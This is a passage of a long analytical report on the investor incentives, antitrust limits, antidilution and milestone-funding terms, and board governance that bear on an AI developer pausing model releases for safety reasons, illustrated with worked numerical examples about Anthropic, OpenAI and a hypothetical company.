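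SpaceX seems much more exposed. Its income from Anthropic should reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that either side could leave the original, smaller deal with 90 days' notice. The September draft described the expanded arrangements as largely cancelable on the same notice. If the current deal kept that term, Anthropic could begin a long training pause, pay SpaceX about $9.3 billion for the notice period, and then stop paying. SpaceX could also give notice, which could slow down Anthropic, its competitor, even if Anthropic didn't want to pause.

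Anthropic had $70.7 billion of compute and infrastructure commitments due in the year from September 30, 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. That is about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its monthly revenue in the third quarter. The company also depends on frequent releases. More than 80% of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. If releases stopped for six months, Anthropic would lose some customers to any competitor with better models, but revenue wouldn't fall by 80%, since most customers could keep using the older ones.

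Anthropic warned in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. That risk looks remote for a pause of a few months, though the company's fixed bills would make one expensive for shareholders. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the listing, which added roughly $100 billion. It could pay the coming year's commitments about three times over without selling anything.

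### When an investor owns both developers

Suppose developer A pauses for six months and its competitor B does not. A's value falls by $60 billion, and B's rises by $50 billion because customers switch. The remaining $10 billion goes to other competitors or disappears. An investor with 10% of A alone loses $6 billion, while an investor with 10% of both has a net loss of $1 billion because the stake in B gains $5 billion.

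If both pause, neither can take the other's customers, but some customers of each switch to other developers or free models, and both companies lose $20 billion.

| Investor | A pauses alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of A | −$6 billion | −$2 billion |
| 10% of B | +$5 billion | −$2 billion |
| 10% of both | −$1 billion | −$4 billion |

On these commercial effects alone, A's investor would much prefer a joint pause to a solo one, while the cross-holder would prefer the solo pause. Owning stakes in competing developers therefore doesn't by itself lead an investor to support an industry-wide slowdown.

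Including the benefit of avoiding accidents changes the calculation. Suppose a serious accident at one developer would cost it $600 billion and the other $400 billion, because customers and governments would turn against the whole industry. A pause at either company cuts the chance of an accident there by five percentage points. If only A pauses, A avoids an expected loss of $30 billion and B avoids one of $20 billion. If both pause, each avoids an expected loss of $50 billion.

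| Investor | A pauses alone | Both pause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of A | −$3 billion | +$3 billion |
| 10% of B | +$7 billion | +$3 billion |
| 10% of both | +$4 billion | +$6 billion |

The two developers now face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by carrying on whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stopped. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management used the same term in September 2026 to explain why he didn't expect AI companies to slow down much. An investor with equal stakes in both developers doesn't face the dilemma, because it collects the benefits at both companies. It would support a pause by one developer or both, and would prefer that both pause.

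This result depends on an accident at one developer also hurting the other. If an accident at A instead drove customers to B, adding $200 billion to B's value, the cross-holder would gain nothing from a joint pause. An accident that frightened people about AI in general would probably hurt both developers, while a security failure at one might help the other.

In practice, investors who own stakes in rival developers also rarely own equal shares of each. In the commercial example, an investor with 10% of A breaks even when A pauses alone if it also owns 12% of B. With a larger stake in B, it would profit from A's pause even if the pause did nothing for safety, so A's other investors would have reason to distrust its advice.

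Microsoft is probably in this position at Anthropic, because it owns less than 5% of Anthropic and perhaps a quarter of OpenAI. Amazon is in the reverse position, because if Anthropic paused alone and the values moved as in the example, Amazon would lose nearly $9 billion on its Anthropic shares and gain about $3 billion through OpenAI. This assumes Amazon completed its $50 billion investment in OpenAI, which would have bought about 6% at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion. Google would break even if its own AI business gained about $8 billion of the $50 billion that moved to competitors.

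Suppliers that sell to the whole industry have a stronger commercial reason to resist a joint pause than a solo one. Nvidia, for example, may lose little if one developer stops ordering chips and a rival orders more to serve that developer's former customers, but it loses two large customers at once if both stop.

### Research on common ownership

Economists have long studied cross-holders under the term "common ownership", usually to ask whether they make companies compete less. In the standard theory, A's managers try to increase A's profit plus w times B's profit. The weight w is zero if A's influential shareholders own none of B, and one if they own equal shares of both. In the example with accidents, a solo pause costs A $30 billion and gives B $70 billion, so A's managers would choose to pause if w were above about 0.43.

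The best-known evidence comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), compared ticket prices on US routes as the overlap between the airlines' shareholders changed, and estimated that common ownership had raised fares by about 3% to 7%. Airlines might have changed fares for other reasons, so the economists also studied BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a rival fund manager. The deal combined the two firms' airline holdings for reasons largely unrelated to fares on particular routes, and fares rose more on routes where it increased shareholder overlap most.

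Critics dispute both the study's index of common ownership and its result. The index combines shareholders' stakes with airlines' market shares, which can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to shareholders. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone, in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), found that the index's correlation with fares came from market shares, not ownership. They also showed that the results depended on how researchers treated airlines in bankruptcy, when shareholders have little control.

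In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023), Miguel Antón, Florian Ederer, Mireia Giné and Schmalz offered an explanation of how a fund that owns only 5% of an airline could affect the fare from Denver to Chicago. They found that companies with more common owners tied executives' pay less closely to company performance. Executives with weaker incentives may compete less hard, even if no shareholder tells them to.

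The basic incentive also applies to AI developers, since an investor with shares in rival companies loses less when one of them gives up business to another. The evidence on influence applies much less well. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no votes, so the usual version of the theory, which measures influence by votes, would give their preferences a weight of zero. Airline fares also change daily and provide millions of data points, whereas AI developers have made only a handful of safety pauses.

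Venture funds that own competing drug start-ups are a closer comparison. In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (2023), Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found that these funds tended to hold back projects and withhold money at the start-up that had fallen behind. An investor in competing AI developers could do something similar by declining to join one developer's next funding round. But the drug funds chose which start-up to slow down by its chance of success, not by the danger of its product. An AI investor acting the same way might support a pause at the weaker developer while the stronger one, which could have the more dangerous model, carried on.

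### What regulators found about investors' influence

In January 2025 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency had ordered all five companies to hand over information. Its staff found that, besides a share of future profits, the cloud companies had obtained consultation rights, some forms of control and some exclusivity, depending on the partnership. Developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud services. The investors could also see confidential technical and financial information.

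The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for developers to change suppliers and for other companies to get computing power. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they weren't studying safety pauses. But access to information matters in a pause too, because a cloud company might learn before other shareholders that a developer had stopped training. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as head of the FTC, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about, as quoted by Lichtenberg.

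Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked more directly at influence. It can review a partnership as a merger if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's commercial policy, a lower threshold than control. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing power. In November 2024 it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It had cleared Amazon's partnership with Anthropic that September because Anthropic's UK business was too small for a merger review, so that decision provides little evidence about Amazon's influence either way.

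These decisions suggest that a large supplier can influence a developer without controlling it, but they describe the partnerships at the time. Anthropic has since promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google. But it also has more suppliers than it did then, so it can resist any one of them more easily. Even so, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may prioritize their own needs or those of competitors they have invested in.

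### What Nadella and Huang said about slowing down

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 proposed a slowdown, independent evaluators inside AI companies, and permission for the companies to coordinate on safety. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded the next day. Huang and Isaac reported in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that he supported outside audits and wider work on turning the proposals into "more than just talk". Asianet Newsable reported that he also called for "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right, which means making AI systems act as people intend.

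Parts of Nadella's statement fit Microsoft's business. He wanted businesses to have broad access to both closed and freely available models, and Microsoft sells access to many models through its cloud. He also said a handful of companies shouldn't control AI, which suits a company whose customers worry about depending on one developer. But slower development across the industry could reduce the value of Microsoft's OpenAI stake and demand for its data centres, so on that point he spoke against at least part of the company's financial interest. He gave no date or amount of slowing from which to estimate the cost.

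Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was much more hostile. The week before Amodei's essay, he suggested that AI companies were emphasising security problems because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. On September 14 he spoke by phone to President Trump in front of a conference audience. Trump said the slowdown argument helped his political opponents and China, and Huang replied, "You're right. We're not going to let that happen, sir."

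Huang's position matches Nvidia's interest as a supplier to nearly every large developer. He may also have believed what he said, since many people who sell no chips made similar arguments. In November, two months after Amodei's essay, Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic's share sale. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation the same month. The investment suggests that Nvidia either expected little slowdown or thought Anthropic was worth the price anyway.

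Other suppliers' positions don't always match their sales interests. Musk agreed that the industry should slow down, even though SpaceX expects billions of dollars a month from Anthropic. A slowdown could hurt that business but might help xAI, another part of SpaceX, catch up. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, also agreed that the industry should slow down. Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, said the debate had "not in the least" changed his long-term outlook for AI chips, citing durable demand from customers using AI products. Broadcom also has some protection from a delay at Anthropic because Anthropic owes about $161.2 billion on equipment leases connected with Broadcom, most of them non-cancelable.

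These public positions on an industry-wide slowdown do not show that any supplier privately pressed a developer to release or withhold a particular model.

### Antitrust limits on a joint pause

An investor with shares in both A and B might try to arrange a joint pause when neither company would pause alone. This could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to produce less, without asking whether it did any good. If A and B agreed not to release models before July, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit output.

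Developers that coordinate a pause through a shared investor still run an antitrust risk. Suppose a shareholder tells developer A that developer B will pause if A does, then takes A's promise back to B. Even if the developers never speak to each other, a court could find a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy with the shareholder at its centre. In 2000, a US appeals court upheld a similar finding against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. Each toy maker agreed on the understanding that its competitors would too.

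A safety motive may not help much either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the law doesn't let competitors decide that competition is harmful. Developers could argue that a short pause for a specific safety test is different, and they might get a more careful review if the pause were part of a genuine joint research or standards project. The legal risk would still be serious, since private parties who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

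In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to cut coal production for climate reasons. The firms denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, without deciding whether the accusations were true. A fund manager considering a campaign for several AI developers to pause together would still have to take the case seriously.

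The law gives investors more room to influence one company than to coordinate several. A shareholder in two competing developers can tell each separately that it would support a pause, as long as it doesn't arrange an agreement between them or share one's confidential plans with the other. It generally can't put the same representative on both boards, because Section 8 of the Clayton Act restricts people from serving as directors of competing companies.

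Amodei asked regulators to let AI companies coordinate. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller developer Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supported independent evaluations but opposed limits that the leading companies negotiated among themselves. Both objections are reasonable, because a joint pause could protect the leading developers from smaller competitors as well as the public from accidents. Using an independent test to determine when the pause ends would reduce that danger, since the companies couldn't extend the pause to suit themselves.

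Investors can also jointly ask a government to order every developer to pause. US courts generally protect lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition, and a government order would bind developers that share no investors.

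## Antidilution rights and funding that depends on milestones

Two investors whose only holdings are shares in the same developer can still disagree about a pause if they bought on different terms. One may have a right to extra shares if the developer later sells stock at a lower price, and a pause can trigger that right by lowering the price of the next funding round. The other may have promised money that it only has to pay once the developer reaches a milestone, and a pause can delay or cancel that payment.

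### What dilution does

Dilution is the fall in an investor's percentage ownership when a company issues shares to someone else. In the invented company, the late investor owns 20 million of 100 million shares. If the company sells 40 million new shares to a newcomer, the late investor's stake drops from 20% to 14.3%. If the newcomer pays a fair price, the smaller stake is worth the same as before because the company has more cash.

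People use "antidilution" loosely for several different rights. Price-based antidilution gives a preferred shareholder more common shares on conversion, at no extra cost, if the company has held a down round in the meantime. A pre-emptive right only lets a holder buy enough of the new issue to keep its percentage. The late investor could keep its 20% by buying 8 million of the 40 million new shares, but at $50 a share that would cost $400 million, which a fund near the end of its life may not have.

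A non-dilutable vote, like the 50.1% that Anthropic's founders hold, protects the holder's control but not its share of payouts. If the late investor had a non-dilutable 20% vote and no other protection, it would keep 20% of the votes after the new issue but get only 14.3% of any dividend.

### The weighted average and the full ratchet

When a holder converts preferred stock into common stock, the number of common shares it gets is the amount it originally paid divided by the conversion price. The conversion price starts out equal to the purchase price, so each preferred share initially converts into one common share. After a down round, price-based antidilution lowers the conversion price, so the same investment converts into more common shares.

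Lawyers for US start-ups often work from NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, a model charter that the American venture capital association publishes. Its typical antidilution clause uses a weighted average:

CP2 = CP1 × (A + B) / (A + C)

CP1 is the conversion price before the new share sale and CP2 is the price afterwards. A is the number of common shares outstanding before the sale, counting preferred shares and options as if their holders had already converted them. B is the number of shares the new money would have bought at CP1, and C is the number the company actually sells.

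Suppose the invented company pauses, runs short of cash and raises $2 billion at $50 a share. The late investor's conversion price is $100 and A is 100 million. At $100 a share, $2 billion would have bought 20 million shares, so B is 20 million. The company sells 40 million shares, so C is 40 million. The new conversion price is $100 × 120/140, or $85.71, and the late investor's $2 billion now converts into 23.3 million shares.

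A full ratchet, which is simpler and harsher, lowers the conversion price all the way to the new sale price. The late investor's conversion price falls to $50, and its $2 billion converts into 40 million shares, twice as many as before.

| Holder | Before the pause | No protection | Weighted average | Full ratchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees | 50% | 35.7% | 34.9% | 31.3% |
| Early fund | 30% | 21.4% | 20.9% | 18.8% |
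| Late investor | 20% | 14.3% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
| New investor | 0% | 28.6% | 27.9% | 25.0% |

The early fund may have the same clause in its contract, but its conversion price is $10, so a sale at $50 does not trigger it. The fund would get extra shares only if the price fell by more than 90%.

The adjustment under a full ratchet also doesn't depend on how much the company raises. If the company sold just $1 million of shares at $50, the late investor would still get 20 million extra shares under a full ratchet, compared with about 2,000 under the weighted average.

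The weighted average comes in broad and narrow versions, depending on what A includes. The broad version, used above, counts everything that could become common stock. A narrow version might count only the founders' 50 million common shares, which would lower the late investor's conversion price to $77.78 and give that investor 17.6% of the company instead of 16.3%.

### Who resists the pause and who resists the new round

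Percentages alone don't show who has lost money. At $50 a share, the original 100 million shares are worth $5 billion, and the new investor's cash brings the company's value to $7 billion. The next table splits that $7 billion according to the percentages above. It treats all shares as common stock and ignores liquidation preferences.

| Holder | Before the pause | No protection | Weighted average | Full ratchet |
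|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and employees | $5 billion | $2.50 billion | $2.44 billion | $2.19 billion |
| Early fund | $3 billion | $1.50 billion | $1.47 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Late investor | $2 billion | $1.00 billion | $1.14 billion | $1.75 billion |
| New investor | | $2.00 billion | $1.95 billion | $1.75 billion |

Without antidilution protection, every existing owner loses half its money, entirely because the share price falls after the pause. The owners therefore all have the same financial reason to resist the pause, but no reason to resist a new round at a fair price.

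A full ratchet gives the shareholders conflicting interests. The late investor loses only 12.5% of its money, while the founders and the early fund lose about 56%. Once the price has fallen to $50, the late investor wants the company to sell new shares, because the sale raises the value of its stake from $1 billion to $1.75 billion. The ratchet costs the early fund about $190 million and the founders about $310 million, so they have reason to resist both the pause and the new round. They would probably rather borrow, cut spending or release the model before the cash runs out.

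That last option is the most worrying for safety, because a ratchet means the founders lose more if the company runs out of money, and they may be deciding how long the pause should last.

The new investor would also object to paying $2 billion for a stake worth $1.75 billion. If it anticipated the ratchet and insisted on a stake worth $2 billion, it would offer only $37.50 a share. The late investor's conversion price would then fall to $37.50 too, and its stake would keep its original value of $2 billion. The early fund would end up with 16.1% of the company, worth $1.13 billion, and the founders with a stake worth $1.88 billion, so together they would bear the entire $5 billion loss.

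The weighted average has a much milder effect, recovering only about $140 million of the late investor's $1 billion loss. The early fund's share of that is about $35 million. Few investors would change their minds about a pause over sums like these.

### Does protection make an investor more tolerant of a pause?

Antidilution protection based on a weighted average gives an investor little reason to be relaxed about a pause. The clause adjusts the holder's share of the company, and in the example it doesn't even restore the original 20%. The adjustment transfers value from the other owners to the holder, but it can't restore value that the company has lost.

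The conclusion is more plausible with a full ratchet, because the holder can pass most or all of the loss to its co-investors. But the ratchet applies whatever causes the share price to fall, including an accident, so it also reduces what the holder would gain from preventing one.

Suppose a patient investor has a $1 billion stake and a 5% discount rate. A six-month pause wouldn't lower the share price, but the delay would cost this investor about $25 million. The pause would cut the chance of an accident by ten percentage points. An accident would halve the value of the stake and force the company to raise money at the lower price.

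Without protection, the investor supports the pause because it saves them an expected $50 million. If a full ratchet covered three quarters of the investor's loss after an accident, the pause would save them only $12.5 million, and they would oppose it. The other shareholders would have even more reason to want a pause, since the ratchet would increase their loss from an accident.

A full ratchet can therefore make its holder more tolerant of a pause that lowers the share price, but less willing to wait through a pause that prevents an accident. But if an accident destroyed the company, the ratchet would be worthless, because the extra shares would be worth nothing.

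### When the extra shares never arrive

Antidilution rights do nothing until the company sells shares at a lower price, which is the strongest reason to doubt that any of this matters much. A developer with plenty of cash can pause and, if its estimated value falls, wait for it to recover before selling more shares.

Anthropic could pause for several months without having to raise money, since its cash reserves and the proceeds of its listing came to well over $200 billion. Amodei said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing," Hindustan Times reported.

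The amounts also become large only if the price falls a long way. If the invented company sold its $2 billion of new shares at $86 instead of $50, the weighted average would be worth about $39 million to the late investor and the full ratchet about $230 million. An ordinary six-month delay seems more likely to cause this smaller fall than to halve the company's value.

NVCA's model charter exempts some share issues from antidilution protection, including shares for employees and, if the parties choose, shares for lenders, suppliers and strategic partners. The invented company could pay part of its cloud bill in shares at $50 during a pause without triggering the late investor's protection if its contract included the supplier exemption. The cloud company would become a strategic investor on favourable terms, and the late investor would have no grounds for complaint under the contract. Such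 exemptions often require approval from particular directors or cap the number of shares.

Investors can also waive their protection. Under the model charter, the company makes no adjustment if enough holders agree in writing, and the parties choose which holders must agree. The late investor decides alone if they require a majority of the affected series, but if they require a majority of all preferred stock, the early fund decides, because it owns 30 million of the 50 million preferred shares. The fund could then waive the late investor's ratchet and save itself about $190 million.

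The early fund might be able to convert all the preferred stock into common stock against the late investor's wishes. The model charter lets a specified group of preferred holders do this by vote. In *Greenmont Capital Partners v. Mary's Gone Crackers* (2012), an investor argued that its right to approve changes to its own series prevented the other preferred holders from forcing it to convert. The Delaware Court of Chancery disagreed, because the investor's series had no blocking vote on conversion.

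A "pay-to-play" clause, another optional term, requires investors to put in more money to keep their protection. If the invented company had a clause that set each investor's required share of the new round by its holdings of preferred stock, the late investor would have to buy 40% of the round, or $800 million of shares. If it bought none, its preferred stock would convert to common stock at the old conversion price, and it would lose both its antidilution right and its liquidation preference. The early fund would have to invest $1.2 billion to keep a $300 million preference, so it would probably let its shares convert.

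Price-based antidilution normally ends when a company lists, since the preferred stock converts to common. But investors keep any extra shares they gained from an earlier down round. The model charter lets the parties make automatic conversion depend on a minimum share price and a minimum amount raised. If a pause pushed the listing price below the minimum, the company would need preferred holders' consent to convert their shares, and those holders could demand something in return.

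### Liquidation preferences after a pause

If the company is sold, a liquidation preference protects the late investor much better than a weighted average does. If a buyer paid $5 billion for the invented company after the pause, the late investor would take its $2 billion first. The early fund would get $1.13 billion and the founders $1.88 billion, the same as in a round at $37.50 with a full ratchet.

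The late investor would therefore prefer a quick sale to a new round with weighted-average protection, which would leave it with a stake worth $1.14 billion. The early fund would get about $1.47 billion from the same round, so it would prefer to raise money and keep going. A buyer might also end the pause.

A new round can weaken the late investor's preference even as antidilution increases its percentage, because new investors often insist on being paid first. If the newcomer's $2 billion ranked ahead of everyone else's money, the company would have to sell for at least $4 billion for the late investor to get all its money back, up from $2 billion before the round.

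A liquidation preference also doesn't usually compensate an investor for delay. If the late investor expected to collect $2 billion in a sale and discounted at 25% a year, a one-year pause would cost it roughly $400 million in present value, even if the sale still covered its preference in full.

Anthropic's investors had ordinary terms of this kind before the listing. The *Anthropic stock* page on Forge Global, a share marketplace, lists the May 2026 shares at $589.01 each, with a liquidation preference equal to that price and a 6% dividend that didn't accumulate if unpaid. In a sale below the round's $965 billion valuation, the May investors would generally have received more by taking their money back than by converting to common stock. But few companies could afford to buy Anthropic for hundreds of billions of dollars, so the preference probably had little effect on how these investors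 viewed a delay.

### Money that depends on an event

Investors may pay in instalments, called tranches, on fixed dates or when the company reaches milestones. They may also lend money that converts into shares if a specified event happens by a deadline, with a right to repayment if it doesn't.

A pause disrupts funding less when instalments depend only on fixed dates, because the money arrives whether or not the developer is releasing models. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia, like SoftBank, planned to put $30 billion into OpenAI in three instalments during 2026. If funding depends on milestones, a pause can prevent the developer from reaching them.

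Suppose the late investor in the invented company has promised to buy another 10 million shares at $100 each, for $1 billion, if the company releases its new model by December 31. The promise lapses after that date. The company pauses in the autumn, and its shares fall to $50. For simplicity, this example leaves out antidilution.

If the company releases the model just in time, the late investor must pay twice the market price. If the pause continues into January, the late investor pays nothing, and the company has to raise the $1 billion from someone else by selling 20 million shares at $50. The missed deadline makes the late investor about $364 million better off and costs the early fund about $136 million and the founders about $227 million.

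The positions reverse if the shares have risen to $150. The late investor wants to buy at $100 before its right expires, and missing the deadline costs it about $364 million. The early fund gains $136 million if the deadline is missed, because the company can sell fewer shares at the higher price. The two investors might disagree strongly, for financial reasons unrelated to safety, over whether a safety test should take until December or January.

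With a repayment right, the company may also have to return money it has already spent. An investor that can demand $1 billion back in January has considerable influence over a developer with little cash, even without a vote.

### Conditions on investments in OpenAI

OpenAI's investors have used deadlines like these, though the publicly known conditions concerned its corporate structure and progress, not safety. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, mostly through convertible notes. According to press reports at the time, it had two years to become a more conventional for-profit company. Accounts differed on whether missing the deadline would turn the notes into ordinary debt or let investors ask for their money back, and the contracts aren't public.

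SoftBank announced in spring 2025 that it and its partners would invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. The total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, before the deadline.

By then, missing the deadline would probably have hurt SoftBank as well as OpenAI. Microsoft's valuation of its 27% stake implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion. At the old price, the last $20 billion from SoftBank and its partners would buy shares worth roughly $33 billion. If OpenAI had missed the deadline and refused the extra money, it could have sold fewer shares to someone else at the higher price. Microsoft and other existing shareholders might then have gained from a delay that cost SoftBank billions. This scenario is calculated from the terms, and there's no evidence that anyone tried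 to delay the restructuring for this reason.

In 2026, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock at the end of March and another $35 billion later. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Amazon had to buy the later shares when OpenAI met certain milestones or listed in the United States, whichever came first. It could also buy them sooner. The agreement would end if Amazon hadn't invested the full amount by December 31, 2028, or earlier in some circumstances.

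The price was the same in every case, at about $688 a share, which is the $35 billion divided by the number of shares in the contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026). Amazon could therefore buy at once at the old price if OpenAI's value rose, but would have a financial reason to wait if a pause halved that value. If such a pause delayed both the milestones and the listing beyond 2028, Amazon would have avoided paying $35 billion for shares worth about $17.5 billion, and OpenAI's other shareholders would have lost the benefit of that overpayment. However, Amazon also sells cloud services to OpenAI, so it might have wanted to keep its customer well funded anyway.

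Outsiders can't tell whether a safety pause would have let Amazon withhold payment, because Amazon blacked out the milestones in the public copy of the contract, along with conditions about "specified events" and commercial agreements. The Information had reported in February that one milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people. But the joint announcement from OpenAI and Amazon said the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months", which suggests the companies expected to meet at least one condition fairly soon.

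Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment in OpenAI by the end of July, including $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after that quarter, according to *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* from the Chinese business site TMTPost. OpenAI still hadn't gone public. Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026) noted that Amazon didn't identify the milestones that released the money. Amazon may also have chosen to pay early, as the contract allowed. Either way, a later pause couldn't stop this money from reaching OpenAI.

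Under the contract's antidilution terms, if the owners of the same series of preferred stock became entitled to a lower conversion price, Amazon would get the same adjustment on shares it hadn't yet bought. The public part of the contract doesn't include the formula, which is in a separate document.

OpenAI would have to lose a lot of value before this clause mattered. Amazon bought in the round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and the valuation reported in November was $1.25 trillion. If the number of shares stayed about the same, the share price would have to fall by roughly a third from November's level before a new sale triggered any adjustment. SoftBank invested its last $30 billion in the same round as Amazon, but it paid less for its earlier shares, so the price would have to fall much further to trigger an adjustment for those.

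### Anthropic's clause before the listing

Anthropic's certificate of incorporation also had antidilution terms before the company's November listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026), describes the version in force that October. The board could issue shares by simple majority vote, but some issuances, such as shares for a new employee option plan, triggered an antidilution adjustment if the director elected by preferred shareholders didn't approve. loops didn't specify whether the adjustment was a weighted average or a full ratchet.

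This looks similar to the employee exemption in NVCA's model charter, which can also depend on particular directors' approval. Suppose that, during a long pause, Anthropic had wanted to give engineers new options at a low price to stop them leaving for a rival that was still releasing models. If the preferred shareholders' director had refused to approve the plan, investors who had paid more per share could have received extra shares, at the expense of founders and existing employees. Being able to refuse would have given the director some bargaining power over the pause, even without a right to veto it.

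The listing has probably ended this conflict. Anthropic described only common stock in its prospectus. The Class A shares that the public bought and the Class N shares held mainly by strategic partners have identical rights apart from voting and conversion. Neither class appears to give its holders extra shares if Anthropic later sells stock below $83.

### Drafting contracts that allow for a pause

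Investors and developers can deal with many of these problems when they negotiate the contract. The table separates terms already in use from terms the writer devised and has not found in any public AI investment contract.

| Term | Status | Effect in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver by vote of the affected series | In use | The late investor alone decides whether to give up its extra shares |
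| End date for a full ratchet | Optional term in NVCA's model charter | After that date, a $50 round leaves the late investor with 14.3% |
| No antidilution for rounds that fund a safety pause | Writer's construction | The late investor falls to 14.3% and the early fund keeps 21.4% |
| Deadline extension for a safety pause | Writer's construction, based on extensions for regulatory approval | The late investor still has to buy its $1 billion of shares if the model comes out after the pause |

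A waiver by class vote is the easiest option to adopt because lawyers already know how to write one. A charter of the AI cloud company CoreWeave, reproduced by the filings site CapEdge, lists waiving the antidilution rights of its Series B preferred stock among several actions that appear to require Series B holders' consent. A consent requirement stops other investors from removing the protection, but it also lets Series B holders refuse a waiver when everyone else wants a rescue round.

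One compromise, also constructed for this report, would let a majority of all preferred holders replace a full ratchet with a weighted average during a safety pause. The late investor would end up with 16.3%, and the early fund couldn't reduce the late investor's protection any further.

Excluding pause-related rounds altogether would require a careful definition of "pause". Otherwise, founders could describe an ordinary product delay as a safety measure and sell shares at a lower price without compensating the late investor. The contract could require an outside evaluator to confirm the safety problem, and limit the exclusion to, say, $2 billion raised within a year.

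The late investor would want something in return. In the example, the ratchet is worth $750 million to it if the company raises money at $50 a share. If the investor saw a 10% chance of such a round after a safety pause, it might ask for about $75 million off the $2 billion it pays for its shares. That seems a reasonable price for removing one of the founders' reasons to end a pause early.

Extending a deadline is simpler. Amazon's contract with OpenAI did this for regulatory approvals. If one was still outstanding on the payment date, the purchase moved to five business days after the approval arrived. A safety extension could work the same way, with a limit of perhaps six months so that the investor didn't face an open-ended commitment. The investors should agree to it at the outset, when neither knows whether the shares will be worth $50 or $150 at the deadline, because by December one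 of them would have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

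## Board seats, vetoes and directors' duties when investors disagree

Antidilution rights and funding milestones change what a pause costs an investor, but they don't let the investor decide whether it happens. In an ordinary venture-backed company, management and the board make that decision, and the board hires the chief executive and can dismiss her. Shareholders elect the directors but rarely vote on what the company sells. Investors who disagree about a pause therefore have to act through the directors they chose, or refuse consent to something else the company needs during the pause.

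### From a safety report to a board vote

Suppose the invented company has five directors. Founders and employees choose two, the early fund and the late investor choose one each, and the fifth is an independent acceptable to everyone. In March the head of safety reports that a finished model can write working malware, and the chief executive decides to hold it back for six months. She could do this on her own authority, as she could with any product with a serious fault. She would probably take it to the board anyway, because the company will miss its revenue forecast. If the founders' two directors back her and both investors' directors object, the independent director has the deciding vote.

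Shareholders don't vote on whether to pause, slow or stage a deployment. Delaware, where most large US start-ups are incorporated, requires a shareholder vote on matters such as a merger or a change to the charter, but leaves product decisions to the board. The protective provisions in the National Venture Capital Association's model charter deal with the company's finances and structure, and they also leave product decisions to the board.

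| Action | Whose consent the NVCA documents require | What it could mean for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Training, releasing or withholding a model | No investor's | Management and the board decide |
| Selling new preferred shares | Preferred holders | Refusal can cut off money for a long pause |
| Borrowing above an agreed limit | Preferred holders, unless the parties let directors approve it | The same |
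| Creating or enlarging an employee share plan | Preferred holders, unless directors approve it (optional term) | Refusal makes it harder to keep engineers |
| Annual budget | Investors' directors | They can reject a budget that assumes no new product |
| Selling or merging the company | Preferred holders | They can block a buyer who would end the pause, or one who would fund it |
| Changing the number of directors | Preferred holders (optional term) | Founders can't add allies before a close vote |

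The budget rule comes from a separate contract, the investors' rights agreement. That agreement now defines an approved budget as one the investors' directors have voted for, according to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*.

Some investors also negotiate rarer vetoes, such as those over hiring and firing executives or "a significant shift in business strategy", according to AngelList, a platform for start-up investing. The strategy veto comes closest to a veto over a pause. A six-month delay to one model probably wouldn't count as a shift in strategy, but an open-ended halt to all training might.

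### How a veto over money affects a pause

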